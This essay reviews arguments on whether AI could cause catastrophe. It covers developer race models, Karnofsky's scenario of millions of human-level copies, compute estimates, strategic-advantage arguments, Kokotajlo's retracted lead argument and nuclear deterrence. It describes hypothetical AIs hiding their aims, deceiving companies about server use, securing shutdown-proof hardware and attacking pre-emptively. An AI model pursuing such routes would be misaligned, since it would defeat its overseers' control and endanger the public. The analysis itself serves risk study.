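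*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety *n* teams would give up in a race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

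A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A larger *μ* means that skill matters more compared with cutting corners.

If two teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1 know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and both choose total safety, each has an even chance of winning. A team that then lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point. This adds about 0.01 to its expected payoff, while the added risk of disaster subtracts only 0.005, because that risk matters only in the half of cases where the team wins. Both teams therefore cut safety until *s* = 0.5, where the gain from a further cut would equal the loss. Each still has an even chance of winning, but the winner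 now causes a disaster half the time, so both teams are worse off than if they had stayed safe.

In general, teams without information choose *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or total safety if that comes to more than 1. Extra teams and extra enmity both raise the danger. Armstrong and his co-authors also considered teams that know their own capability, and teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

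| Teams and enmity | No capabilities known | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The risk is lowest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are, a result that surprised the three researchers. A team that knows it is weak has the most reason to cut corners. When everyone's capability is public, a leader with a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. More teams mean more danger, with one exception. If skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

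These formulas don't include the length of the race, so the result is the same whether it lasts ten weeks or ten years. Armstrong and colleagues add that in a race that takes some time, teams may gradually lower their precautions in response to one another. But they also assume that the first AI will be very powerful and transformative, which brings back part of the classical argument. If takeoff is gradual and the leader gains only a few months of extra revenue, coming second is not so bad, which corresponds to a low *e* in the model. With *e* at 0.25, *μ* at 1 and no information, up to four teams would all choose total safety.

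### What later work changed

The model also assumes that teams choose only once, that they cannot make agreements, and that no government watches them. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper, a reader suggested adding a regulator and pointed out that AI needs some kinds of safety to be useful in the real world. *To regulate or not* (2019) replaced the single choice with a race of many rounds, in which safe teams pay more and move more slowly, while unsafe teams risk a setback that wipes out their own winnings.

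In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a race of this kind. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe one moved them a step and a half. Unsafe choices paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The researchers expected players to be more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but found no significant difference. They then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose unsafely after their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also took more risks, though this result was significant in only one of the two fullest statistical models. These later findings need to be replicated, and a player who risks only their own winnings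 is in a very different position from a company that risks everyone's lives.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two reasons for racing. A lab that arrives early has a better chance of winning the commercial prize, and it bears only part of the danger its speed adds, since a catastrophe would destroy its rivals' stakes as well. In Gan's main scenario, three labs race through takeoff in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that would best serve the labs' joint interests, takeoff would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4 per cent. The labs thus race even though all of them would prefer a slower pace.

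Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the labs would race at that speed. Delay helps in the model because Gan also assumes that safety knowledge keeps growing with time. The comparison between policies is therefore more informative than the absolute figures. If one lab alone adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partway. If the race goes on, requiring every lab to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety, instead of 5 per cent, lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 54 per cent.

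### Companies lose from disasters too

Even a selfish company has some reason for restraint, because a catastrophe that destroyed it would end its profits. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine when this reason is enough. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. If the more advanced AI is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. When it is high, full-speed racing is no longer stable, and the leader waits for the threshold to catch up, even without a treaty or any concern for the public. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

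This is a serious objection to treating every race as a race to the bottom. But companies act on the risk they believe in, so when a hidden flaw makes the risk look low, they race when they should not. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy also makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can keep a new model to itself for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This seems to contradict the 2013 model, in which ignorance is safest, but teams in that model choose only once. They can therefore use information to compete but not to check whether a rival is keeping an agreement.

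Governments can change the incentives too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) grants that liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems may prevent competition from reducing safety. A company that has to pay for the damage its AI agents do has a reason to find the cause before the next release.

### Past restraint

People have given up dangerous technologies before, most easily when the harm was plain and they had little to lose by stopping. The United States banned most uses of the pesticide DDT in 1972, after it had helped bring the bald eagle and other birds close to extinction. Farmers could use other pesticides instead.

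Nuclear weapons are a less hopeful precedent. South Africa dismantled its arsenal, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union. The major nuclear powers signed treaties and reduced their arsenals, but none gave up its ability to deter an attack. Rivalry limited how far they would disarm, even though everyone could see the danger.

At the Asilomar conference in 1975, molecular biologists agreed to limit recombinant DNA experiments, which join genetic material from different organisms, until they knew more about the dangers. They acted before anybody had been hurt, as people would have to do with a hidden flaw in AI. But their field was small and had little commercial money in it. AI in 2026 resembles the nuclear case more, because the leaders expect a large advantage and fear what their rivals would do with it.

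### What developers and governments did in 2026

Developers have sometimes paused or delayed work on a model without waiting for their rivals to do the same. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios. In August, Miranda (2026) reported in *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* that OpenAI had stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks after finding risks in Astra, its next model. The following month, OpenAI held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Anthropic delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security.

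These sacrifices were small, though. Two weeks is enough to install better monitoring but probably not to find out why a model misbehaves. A company that holds back a release can also still use the model internally, including for research on the next one. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely, some wanted training to stop, and some feared that executives would put profits first. Worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter, so we can't infer from this what most employees think. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage.

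Governments have mostly asked developers for information and promises. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in letting a US agency examine models before release, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Such rules should raise *d*, because more people will look for flaws and hear about them. They do less to raise *f*, because neither law requires a developer to stop building stronger systems until it has found the cause of a fault.

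The federal government responded to that summer's incidents with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed on 29 September. It calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) described it as self-regulation, and Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start". Gan notes that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so each lab gains as much from going faster as it did before.

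### Where competition falls short of fast takeoff

Competition can replace fast takeoff in one part of the case for catastrophic risk, because it can also leave visible flaws uncorrected, though less reliably. People could not give themselves more time in a takeoff lasting a day, however willing they were, but they can end a race by agreement or by law. A bad enough accident may make them more willing to do so, and a gradual takeoff would leave them time to act. An argument from competition therefore depends on a further premise about politics, that governments and companies will keep failing to restrain themselves as the danger becomes clearer.

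The argument from competition doesn't support the claim that weaker AIs will hide their aims. An AI that waits until it can win is dangerous whether or not its developer is racing, and that part of the case depends on *h*.

Competition also cannot make a single project dominant. If anything, it makes dominance less likely, because developers in a close race stay close, and the first misaligned AI would then have rivals of nearly equal strength. Catastrophe would have to happen in a world with several powerful AIs, perhaps because they share a flaw, or because one of them could do fatal damage without being far ahead.

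The two premises are linked, however. In Gan's scenario, the race shortens takeoff from nearly six years to a year and a half. Competition may therefore leave people time only to patch each fault, even if takeoff would otherwise have been slow enough for them to trace it to its cause.

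## Could AI no smarter than the best humans cause a catastrophe?

In a close race between developers, the first misaligned AI able to do serious harm may be only slightly ahead of its rivals. If takeoff is also gradual, that AI may be no smarter than the best humans. Bostrom gave his AI superhuman capability to guarantee that it would win. An AI without that capability would need another advantage, such as its speed, its numbers or the things people have let it control.

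### What "human-level" leaves out

An AI can become more powerful without getting any smarter. Suppose it is exactly as good at programming as the best human programmer. One copy running at human speed does the work of one excellent employee. If it runs ten times as fast, it does a week's work in half a day. Ten thousand copies make a large company, and if they share everything they learn and never quarrel, the company may work better than any that people could staff. If somebody then gives them the passwords to a bank, they can do things that even the best outside programmer can't.

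Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, based on speed, the combined work of many minds, and quality of thought, as the computer scientists Barak and Edelman point out in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). By his definition, an AI that never has a thought beyond a good scientist's ability could still count as superintelligent if it thought fast enough or ran in enough copies. Some of the disagreement over whether catastrophe requires superintelligence is therefore about what the word means. The question here is whether AI could cause a catastrophe without superhuman quality of thought.

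Even if we consider only the quality of its work, whether AI has reached human level depends on the task. Barak and Edelman note that even the best human chess players have no chance against software that runs on an ordinary laptop. But when Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, gave six general-purpose models real tasks from its own work, none met the standard it sets for an employee. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (November 2026) reports that this was true even of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models that lead its general index of capabilities.

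Humans also become more capable as their tools improve, so an AI that outperforms an unaided expert may have little advantage over an expert with good tools. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) gives the example of an AI that makes art, which would be much faster than an artist of 2015 but hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 who had an image generator.

### Winning by numbers

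Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that AIs could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, he set aside why AIs might turn against humanity and asked only what would happen if they did. He imagined a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. He thought people should worry about them, and therefore about an equally large population of AIs with the same skills.

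His estimate of the population relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. He assumed that training the first human-level AI, around 2036, would take 10^30 operations and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations a second. The developer could therefore use the computing power that trained the AI to run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for a year. That many copies is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to fit more copies on it.

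People might respond by switching off the servers. Karnofsky expects the AIs to behave mostly well while their numbers grow and they acquire what he calls an "AI headquarters", property and servers that are safe from shutdown. Human allies might rent it for them, or the AIs might deceive a company about what its own servers were doing. Karnofsky doubts that limiting the number of AIs would remove the danger, because plenty of computing power would then be available to rent, and a single AI that escaped human control could use it to multiply with little competition.

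Grace doubts that human-level intelligence brings much power by itself. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American can order drinks from across the oceans because they have other people's discoveries and a society to trade with. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the century's great mathematicians, working on it. Grace argues that we should therefore not expect one AI slightly better than a person to invent better weapons than a whole society can.

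This is a strong objection to the idea of a lone human-level AI taking over the world. It is weaker against Karnofsky's scenario, because 300 million copies would be a society of their own. Grace accepts that the AIs' combined capability matters. She thinks that AIs which together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, and that AIs as capable as a million human civilizations probably could. In her view, the usual argument lacks any estimate of where between these extremes the first advanced AIs would fall.

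### How many copies could one company run?

Recent figures give a rough answer. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, and finds that the computing power used in such runs has grown about fivefold a year. So take a cluster of chips that performs 10^27 operations in 100 days:

10^27 operations ÷ 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10^20 operations a second

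Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 uses between 1 × 10^11 and 6 × 10^11 operations per token. At 4 × 10^11 operations per token, the cluster produces about 290 million tokens a second. Epoch AI also estimates that humans think at 380 words a minute, or about 8 tokens a second. If each AI worker needs 10 tokens a second, the cluster can run about 29 million workers around the clock.

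This number is probably too high, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. *Memory-Bound Inference* gives the example of a small model whose 7 billion parameters take up 14 gigabytes. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, needs 4.2 milliseconds to read them but only about 7 microseconds to do the arithmetic. Companies reduce the waste by handling many requests together, so that one reading of the parameters serves them all. But the chip also has to read a separate record of the text so far for each request, and this record gets longer as the task goes on. Memory therefore limits AI workers with long projects more than it limits a chatbot that answers short questions.

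Epoch AI assumes that chips running models do only 5 to 30 per cent of the arithmetic they are capable of. Chips usually use more of their capacity during training. To take invented figures, if the cluster worked at 40 per cent of capacity in training and 10 per cent afterwards, it could run 7 million workers instead of 29 million.

An even larger uncertainty is how many tokens a day's work takes. Human thinking speed implies about 240,000 in eight hours. But when METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, gave GPT-5 software tasks, the model used 100,000 to a million tokens for each hour a person would have needed, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* suggests watching whether future systems can stay in the low millions or low tens of millions of tokens per day of work.

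The table shows how much this matters. Its middle column assumes 10^25 operations a day, which is the imaginary cluster's output and also Epoch AI's estimate of what OpenAI had available for running models in 2025, after allowing for unused arithmetic capacity. The last column assumes that OpenAI used all its computing power to run workers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) put that total at the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, which is 3.6 times the computing power assumed in the middle column. Both columns use 4 × 10^11 operations per token.

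| Tokens for one day's work | Workers on 10^25 operations a day | Workers on all of OpenAI's chips |
|---|---|---|
| 240,000 | 100 million | 380 million |
| 800,000 | 31 million | 110 million |
| 8 million | 3 million | 11 million |
| 30 million | 0.8 million | 3 million |

Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 was that AI could supply the equivalent of 7 million human workers, but only for tasks it could already do. The 90 per cent confidence interval ran from 400,000 to about 300 million. Some earlier estimates for fully human-level AI were higher. *Counting AGIs* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expected perhaps 100 million human-equivalents.

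Seven million workers would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer and about 700 times the staff of the leading AI labs. But there would be only one such worker for every 700 people of working age. One company's AIs could therefore outnumber the human experts in a field such as AI research long before they could outnumber humanity.

The number of AI workers may grow quickly. Epoch AI found that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold, which suggests that memory is becoming less of a constraint. If OpenAI's capacity grew at the faster rate, 11 million AI workers would become 5 billion in about four years. Without gains in efficiency, however, those 5 billion would need as much electricity as 600 million American homes, several times the number that exist.

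Making each AI worker faster is harder than adding more workers. Epoch AI found that the speed at which chips can run a typical model rises roughly with the cube root of their memory bandwidth, the rate at which they can read data, so doubling the speed by increasing bandwidth takes roughly eight times as much.

### Harm without world control

AIs might cause a catastrophe without outnumbering or defeating people. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, proposed a lower bar than a decisive strategic advantage. An AI has what he calls a major strategic advantage if it is strong enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He counts an event as catastrophic if it kills at least ten million people, or about one person in 800, so such a catastrophe could fall far short of extinction.

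Sotala argues that one or two "crucial capabilities", such as skill in cyberwarfare, biological warfare or manipulating people, may be enough for an AI to reach this bar, even if it isn't superhuman at everything. The better the world's defences are, the more skilled the AI has to be. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the chapter the post is based on, Sotala adds that crucial capabilities could appear anywhere between narrow AI and full superintelligence. He also points out that whoever controls a nuclear arsenal could start a world war with no more than human intelligence, because the danger comes entirely from their position.

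An AI might also attack before it was likely to win. Suppose two AIs could each take over the world if they prepared for long enough. If one expects the other to attack soon, it has reason to attack first, even if it would probably lose. In one of Sotala's scenarios, many weak AIs reason like this, and several do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Such attacks could serve as warning shots, but Sotala worries that they would also disrupt the institutions people need to deal with the next AI.

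Alex Mennen (2017) argued in *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion* that AI could gain a decisive advantage without an intelligence explosion. AIs may become better than people at taking over the world before they become better than people at building AI, in which case a takeover could come first. This order was easier to imagine in 2017, when AIs were poor programmers, than it is now. But Mennen also argued that an explosion might not happen because an AI may decide not to build a successor if it cannot make sure the successor will share its aims.

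Mennen acknowledged that the argument is weaker without an intelligence explosion. The AI would be ahead of humans by a smaller margin, so an attempted takeover would be more likely to fail. Containment would be more useful, people would have more warning, and several AIs would probably reach the same position at about the same time.

The philosopher Leonard Dung drew a much stronger conclusion in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* (2024). Dung argues that by 2100 people will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering humanity, that somebody will build it, and that some AI of this kind will be misaligned, try to disempower humanity and succeed. Dung does not assume superintelligence. An AI might need to be better than humans only in some fields that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It would also be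 able to work without rest, coordinate almost instantly and copy itself.

Dung calls an AI "capable" of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed whenever it tried, so the last step of the argument is true almost by definition. The first premise must therefore account for any human resistance. Dung supports that premise by comparing AI with humans, who came to dominate other mammals through superior cognition. Grace disputes this kind of reasoning, observing that elephants do not rule gnats. The comparison with other mammals is also least helpful for an AI that thinks no better than the best humans, because it lacks that superiority over them. It would have to win through its numbers, speed or access.

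### Servers, factories and weapons

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) criticizes the wider debate for lacking step-by-step accounts of how AI could get from its current abilities to a catastrophic threat. Karnofsky is more specific than most, but his story becomes vaguer towards the end. It is easy to see how AIs might rent servers, but he only lists possible ways they could overpower every army on Earth, such as building military robots, developing new weapons and disabling other people's equipment.

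Blake Richards and his co-authors argued that even a superintelligence would at first depend on people for energy and chips. A superintelligence might invent a way to replace them, but human-level AIs would have to build mines, factories and supply chains over years, as people would. This is a strong reason to doubt an early takeover, but a weaker one to doubt that an AI could cause a catastrophe by miscalculating or by pursuing an aim it can achieve without surviving.

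Hiding a large population of AIs would be difficult too. If a day's work takes 8 million tokens, a million AI workers need about 150,000 H100s and 170 megawatts, as much power as about 130,000 American homes use. That would be hard to hide at a single site, although a customer who rented the same capacity across many data centres might not attract attention. If a day's work takes only 240,000 tokens, the million workers need 5 megawatts and would be much easier to hide.

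People also have billions of bodies and most of the world's weapons, while AIs without robots need people to do physical work for them. Karnofsky would reply that this describes the world before people use AI everywhere. He expects companies and governments to let AIs operate vehicles, factory robots and perhaps military drones, because that will be profitable or useful. If the AI running a country's drones is misaligned, the country can't rely on them for protection.

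### Plans in an unpredictable world

Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people at software engineering, hacking and much of science. They doubt that it will be much better than people at long-term strategy, because events are harder to predict the further away they are. Sophisticated weather models easily beat simple rules at forecasting a few days ahead, but their advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer. A plan to take over the world may run for years and depend on how thousands of people react, so extra intelligence might add little to it.

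Barak and Edelman support this with test scores from the Swedish army. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, while future doctors had scored 1.2 above. They argue that if the ability to process information were the key to long-term leadership, the company leaders should have scored far higher. The evidence is indirect, since companies choose their leaders for many reasons and no Swedish conscript differed from the rest as much as a future AI might.

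Barak and Edelman also expect long plans to be hard to learn. If each step of a plan has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, and an AI in training gets a reward only for completing the plan, it would succeed in 37 per cent of its attempts at a 100-step plan but only about once in 23,000 attempts at a 1,000-step plan. It would get very little feedback to learn from on the longer plan, and it could not restart the real world as it can a game of chess.

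These are good reasons to doubt stories in which an AI foresees every move. They are less of a problem for Karnofsky's AIs, which mostly wait for an opportunity and then take it. An AI can change its plans as events unfold, and its opponents cannot see far ahead either. One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay replied that an AI needs to find only one plan that works. Limited foresight is also a bigger obstacle to lasting control of the world than to great damage, because wrecking something takes less foresight than governing it for decades.

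### Defenders with AI of their own

A misaligned AI would have to defeat people who were using AI themselves. Barak and Edelman imagine a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a company run entirely by AI. They think AIs with only short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or finding a bug in a program, will provide most of the benefits of AI without having any reason to seize power. People could use them to make computer systems more secure and to monitor other AIs. A commenter on Mennen's post similarly concluded that an AI would have to be considerably superhuman to defeat humans and computers working together.

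The distribution of computing power favours the defenders. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI accounted for about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced labs together probably used less than half. If every AI at one company of OpenAI's size turned against humanity, the rest of the world would have roughly six to nine times as much computing power to use against them.

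This assumes that the defenders' AIs stay loyal, and the balance would change completely if copies at different companies acted together. Even with loyal AIs, defence can be harder than attack. If defenders have to protect 200 vital systems, and each has a 99 per cent chance of withstanding an attack, the chance that all 200 survive is only 13 per cent. Defenders also have to install their protections in old hospitals and waterworks, which takes time even if an AI can design them in an afternoon. A participant in an online discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* thought that aligned AIs might stop the others, but that counting on it "does not seem very safe".

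### How access can replace cleverness

AI no smarter than the best humans could take over the world only if several other conditions were met. It would need an enormous number of copies, or enough speed to make up for having fewer, and most of them would have to work towards the same end. They would need servers and power that people could not cut off, and machines or human helpers to act for them. People would also have to lack loyal AI of similar strength. These conditions could all be met, but the AI's ability alone would not guarantee them. A catastrophe of the size that Sotala describes could happen with far fewer copies and without secure servers or power, if an AI had one dangerous skill, the means to use it and a poorly defended target.

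Most of these conditions depend on what people let AI do. Sotala lists reasons why people might release an AI on purpose, whereas in the classical story it escapes from developers who are trying to confine it. They might want to make money, keep up with competitors or commit crimes, or they might trust the AI, believe it deserves freedom, or be desperate. An AI could also take charge without being released. If its advice to a company has never been wrong, managers may be afraid to ignore it, and the AI will be in charge while officially only advising. One of the four routes to a decisive advantage in Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) is a gradual transfer of economic control to AIs, which could later use their position to become more powerful.

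An argument that relies on AIs having access is easier to resist than one that relies on superintelligence, because people can refuse to grant access. Grace notes that AIs might have no legal rights or wages, and that their owners would keep the money they earned. Such AIs would have trouble accumulating power through ordinary work, however good they were at it. But an AI that can act by itself is usually worth more to its owner than one that needs permission, and a company in a race may not want to give up that extra value.

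The risk from a human-level model therefore depends heavily on how people use it. People cannot learn from a test of the model's abilities how many copies a company will run or what systems the company will connect them to. If one company used a model to draft letters and another used the same model to operate a power grid, the dangers would be very different.

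## Does the argument need a single dominant AI?

If takeoff is gradual and several developers are racing, the leader's rivals will have AIs that are almost as good. The case for catastrophe then needs either a way for one AI to pull ahead anyway, or a way for many AIs to produce the same result.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his retraction

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one project could pull ahead. He accepted Christiano's prediction that the arrival of advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but happen 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo thought that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he estimated that the Germany of 1939 would have had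 about a 90 per cent chance of defeating the whole world of 1910. If progress becomes 10 times faster, a 3-year lead should give the same advantage as 30 years did then, and if it becomes 100 times faster, a 0.3-year lead should.

Critics usually objected that no project could get so far ahead unless it innovated faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo replied that the leader can use everything other people publish as well as its own secrets, so it only has to keep more secrets than any single rival. He expected leaks to speed up much less than research, because people and institutions would stay much as they are. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to build a bomb. He thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project or AI would be able to take over the world, even in a gradual takeoff.

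Kokotajlo withdrew this argument in January 2021. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused two measures of a lead: the number of secret ideas a project has, and the time its rivals would need to catch up. If every project kept all its discoveries secret, the leader would stay equally far ahead in time. He compared this to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind. In practice, a leading project might make 10 per cent of the discoveries it uses and get the other 90 per cent from public research, which its rivals can use too. Its lead in secret ideas would then grow slightly, but its lead in time would shrink dramatically.

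Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world publishes 100 useful ideas a year and the leading project has 100 secret ones. Its rivals need about a year to catch up. If research everywhere then becomes ten times faster, rivals will gain 1,000 ideas a year. Even if the leader triples its stock of secrets to 300, they will catch up in less than four months, so its lead in time will have shrunk by 70 per cent.

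Kokotajlo still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive if a project could keep it, and that leads of this size are reasonably common. He gave up only the claim that a project had a good chance of keeping one while the whole world sped up around it. He made an exception for a single company that did 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, which he thought would probably be enough.

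The invented numbers help explain the exception. The world produces 3,000 ideas in thirty years at the old pace, or in three years at ten times that pace, so on Kokotajlo's assumptions the leader needs about 3,000 secret ideas however fast the world is moving. If it makes 10 per cent of all discoveries and everyone else publishes theirs, it will reach 3,000 only after the world has made 30,000, which would take 300 years at the old pace. A company that makes 30 per cent needs only 100 years' worth of progress, which could happen in a three-year takeoff if research ran at about 33 times its old speed.

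It isn't clear that any company is close to 30 per cent. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power, though its share of important discoveries may differ. A government could raise the figure by merging its country's companies into one secret project. Christiano agreed that a major nation might pull ahead and win a war easily, and doubted only that a company could.

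In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) also thinks a world of many AIs is more likely, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware is slow to expand and no leading developer is far ahead of the others. One developer could quickly pull ahead, though, if it stopped publishing while the others continued.

### Does the length of takeoff decide who wins?

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reached a surprising answer in a draft on what they call the polarity problem. In their model, an AI's takeoff ends when it is free to pursue its own goals and able to plan an attack or a defence. The first AI to finish attacks the second as soon as it can, and wins unless the second has already completed its defence. So a single AI remains if:

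attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 10. If the second AI is 15 days behind, its defence is ready after 25 days and both AIs survive. If it is 60 days behind, the first AI wins. For a given lag, a three-year takeoff gives the same result as a one-week takeoff, because both AIs have to go through it.

This seems to contradict Bostrom, who thought a short takeoff made a single winner more likely. But in the model, only the second AI can resist, and it cannot start preparing until its own takeoff is over. That is a reasonable simplification if takeoff lasts a week. If takeoff lasted three years, the second AI would become useful for defence long before its takeoff finished, and so would many weaker AIs. Governments, including some with nuclear weapons, would also have time to react.

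### Nuclear weapons as a limit on dominance

A country with much better AI than its rivals can't dominate them if they can destroy its cities. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who work on technology and security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made this argument in an interview that the careers advice group 80,000 Hours published in March 2026. They pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet there are strict limits on what the United States can force Russia to do.

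These limits depend on a secure second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. An attacker could try to remove a rival's ability to retaliate by destroying all its weapons at once, cutting the links between its leaders and forces, or shooting down the missiles it launches in return. AI might help with each of these. For example, it could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors to find submarines, or search satellite images for the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles.

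Even an attacker that found most of the weapons could lose everything it hoped to gain by missing one submarine, which may carry as many as 200 warheads. The defender can cheaply add to the attacker's uncertainty by using decoys, hanging netting over roads or moving its trucks more often. Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines, for example, carry sealed letters that may instruct their commanders to fire if the country has been destroyed. Above all, nobody can rehearse the attack, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that a president would risk the country on an AI's assessment that it had found every Chinese weapon.

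Some strategists doubt that an attacker needs such certainty. Destroying 90 per cent of 300 warheads leaves 30, a number most academic theorists would consider unacceptable. But American policy has long treated the difference between losing two cities and losing twenty as important. A leader who thinks this way, and who expects to lose the contest later, might attack without being sure of complete success.

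Falling costs are a longer-term threat to deterrence. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that complete disarming strikes have been physically possible but prohibitively expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles has the advantage. That advantage shifts to the side building interceptors if AI does most of the engineering and cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s a country with a large AI lead could afford radar satellites that detect submarине wakes, underwater drones that follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

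These systems would take years to build, and rivals would see them going up. If a rival is eight months behind in AI and the satellites take five years, it will have equally cheap engineers long before the system is ready. Pimpale's argument therefore requires a lasting lead, which Kokotajlo no longer expects in a gradual takeoff. A fast takeoff is more dangerous because the leader's AI may improve faster than other states can adapt. Winter-Levy warned that even in a slower takeoff, better analysis of intelligence already collected could leave rivals briefly vulnerable without their noticing. He and Lalwani also worry that states that fear for their weapons will let lower-ranking officers launch them, making an accidental war more likely.

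Deterrence would restrain a misaligned AI only if retaliation threatened something it valued. It might not care about cities, though it would probably care about the data centres and power stations it ran on. Nuclear weapons are also of little use against a takeover from within. Kokotajlo imagined a company, already controlled by its own AIs, that gained control of the American government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery" rather than by fighting it. Other nuclear powers would remain, however, so AIs would have to succeed in several countries to control the whole world this way. That might be easier for many AIs than for one.

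### Many AIs acting at once

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how AI could cause a catastrophe without a single dominant system. In the first part, humans gradually lose influence without any coordinated act. The second part ends in a sudden breakdown, but no AI has to be far ahead of the others.

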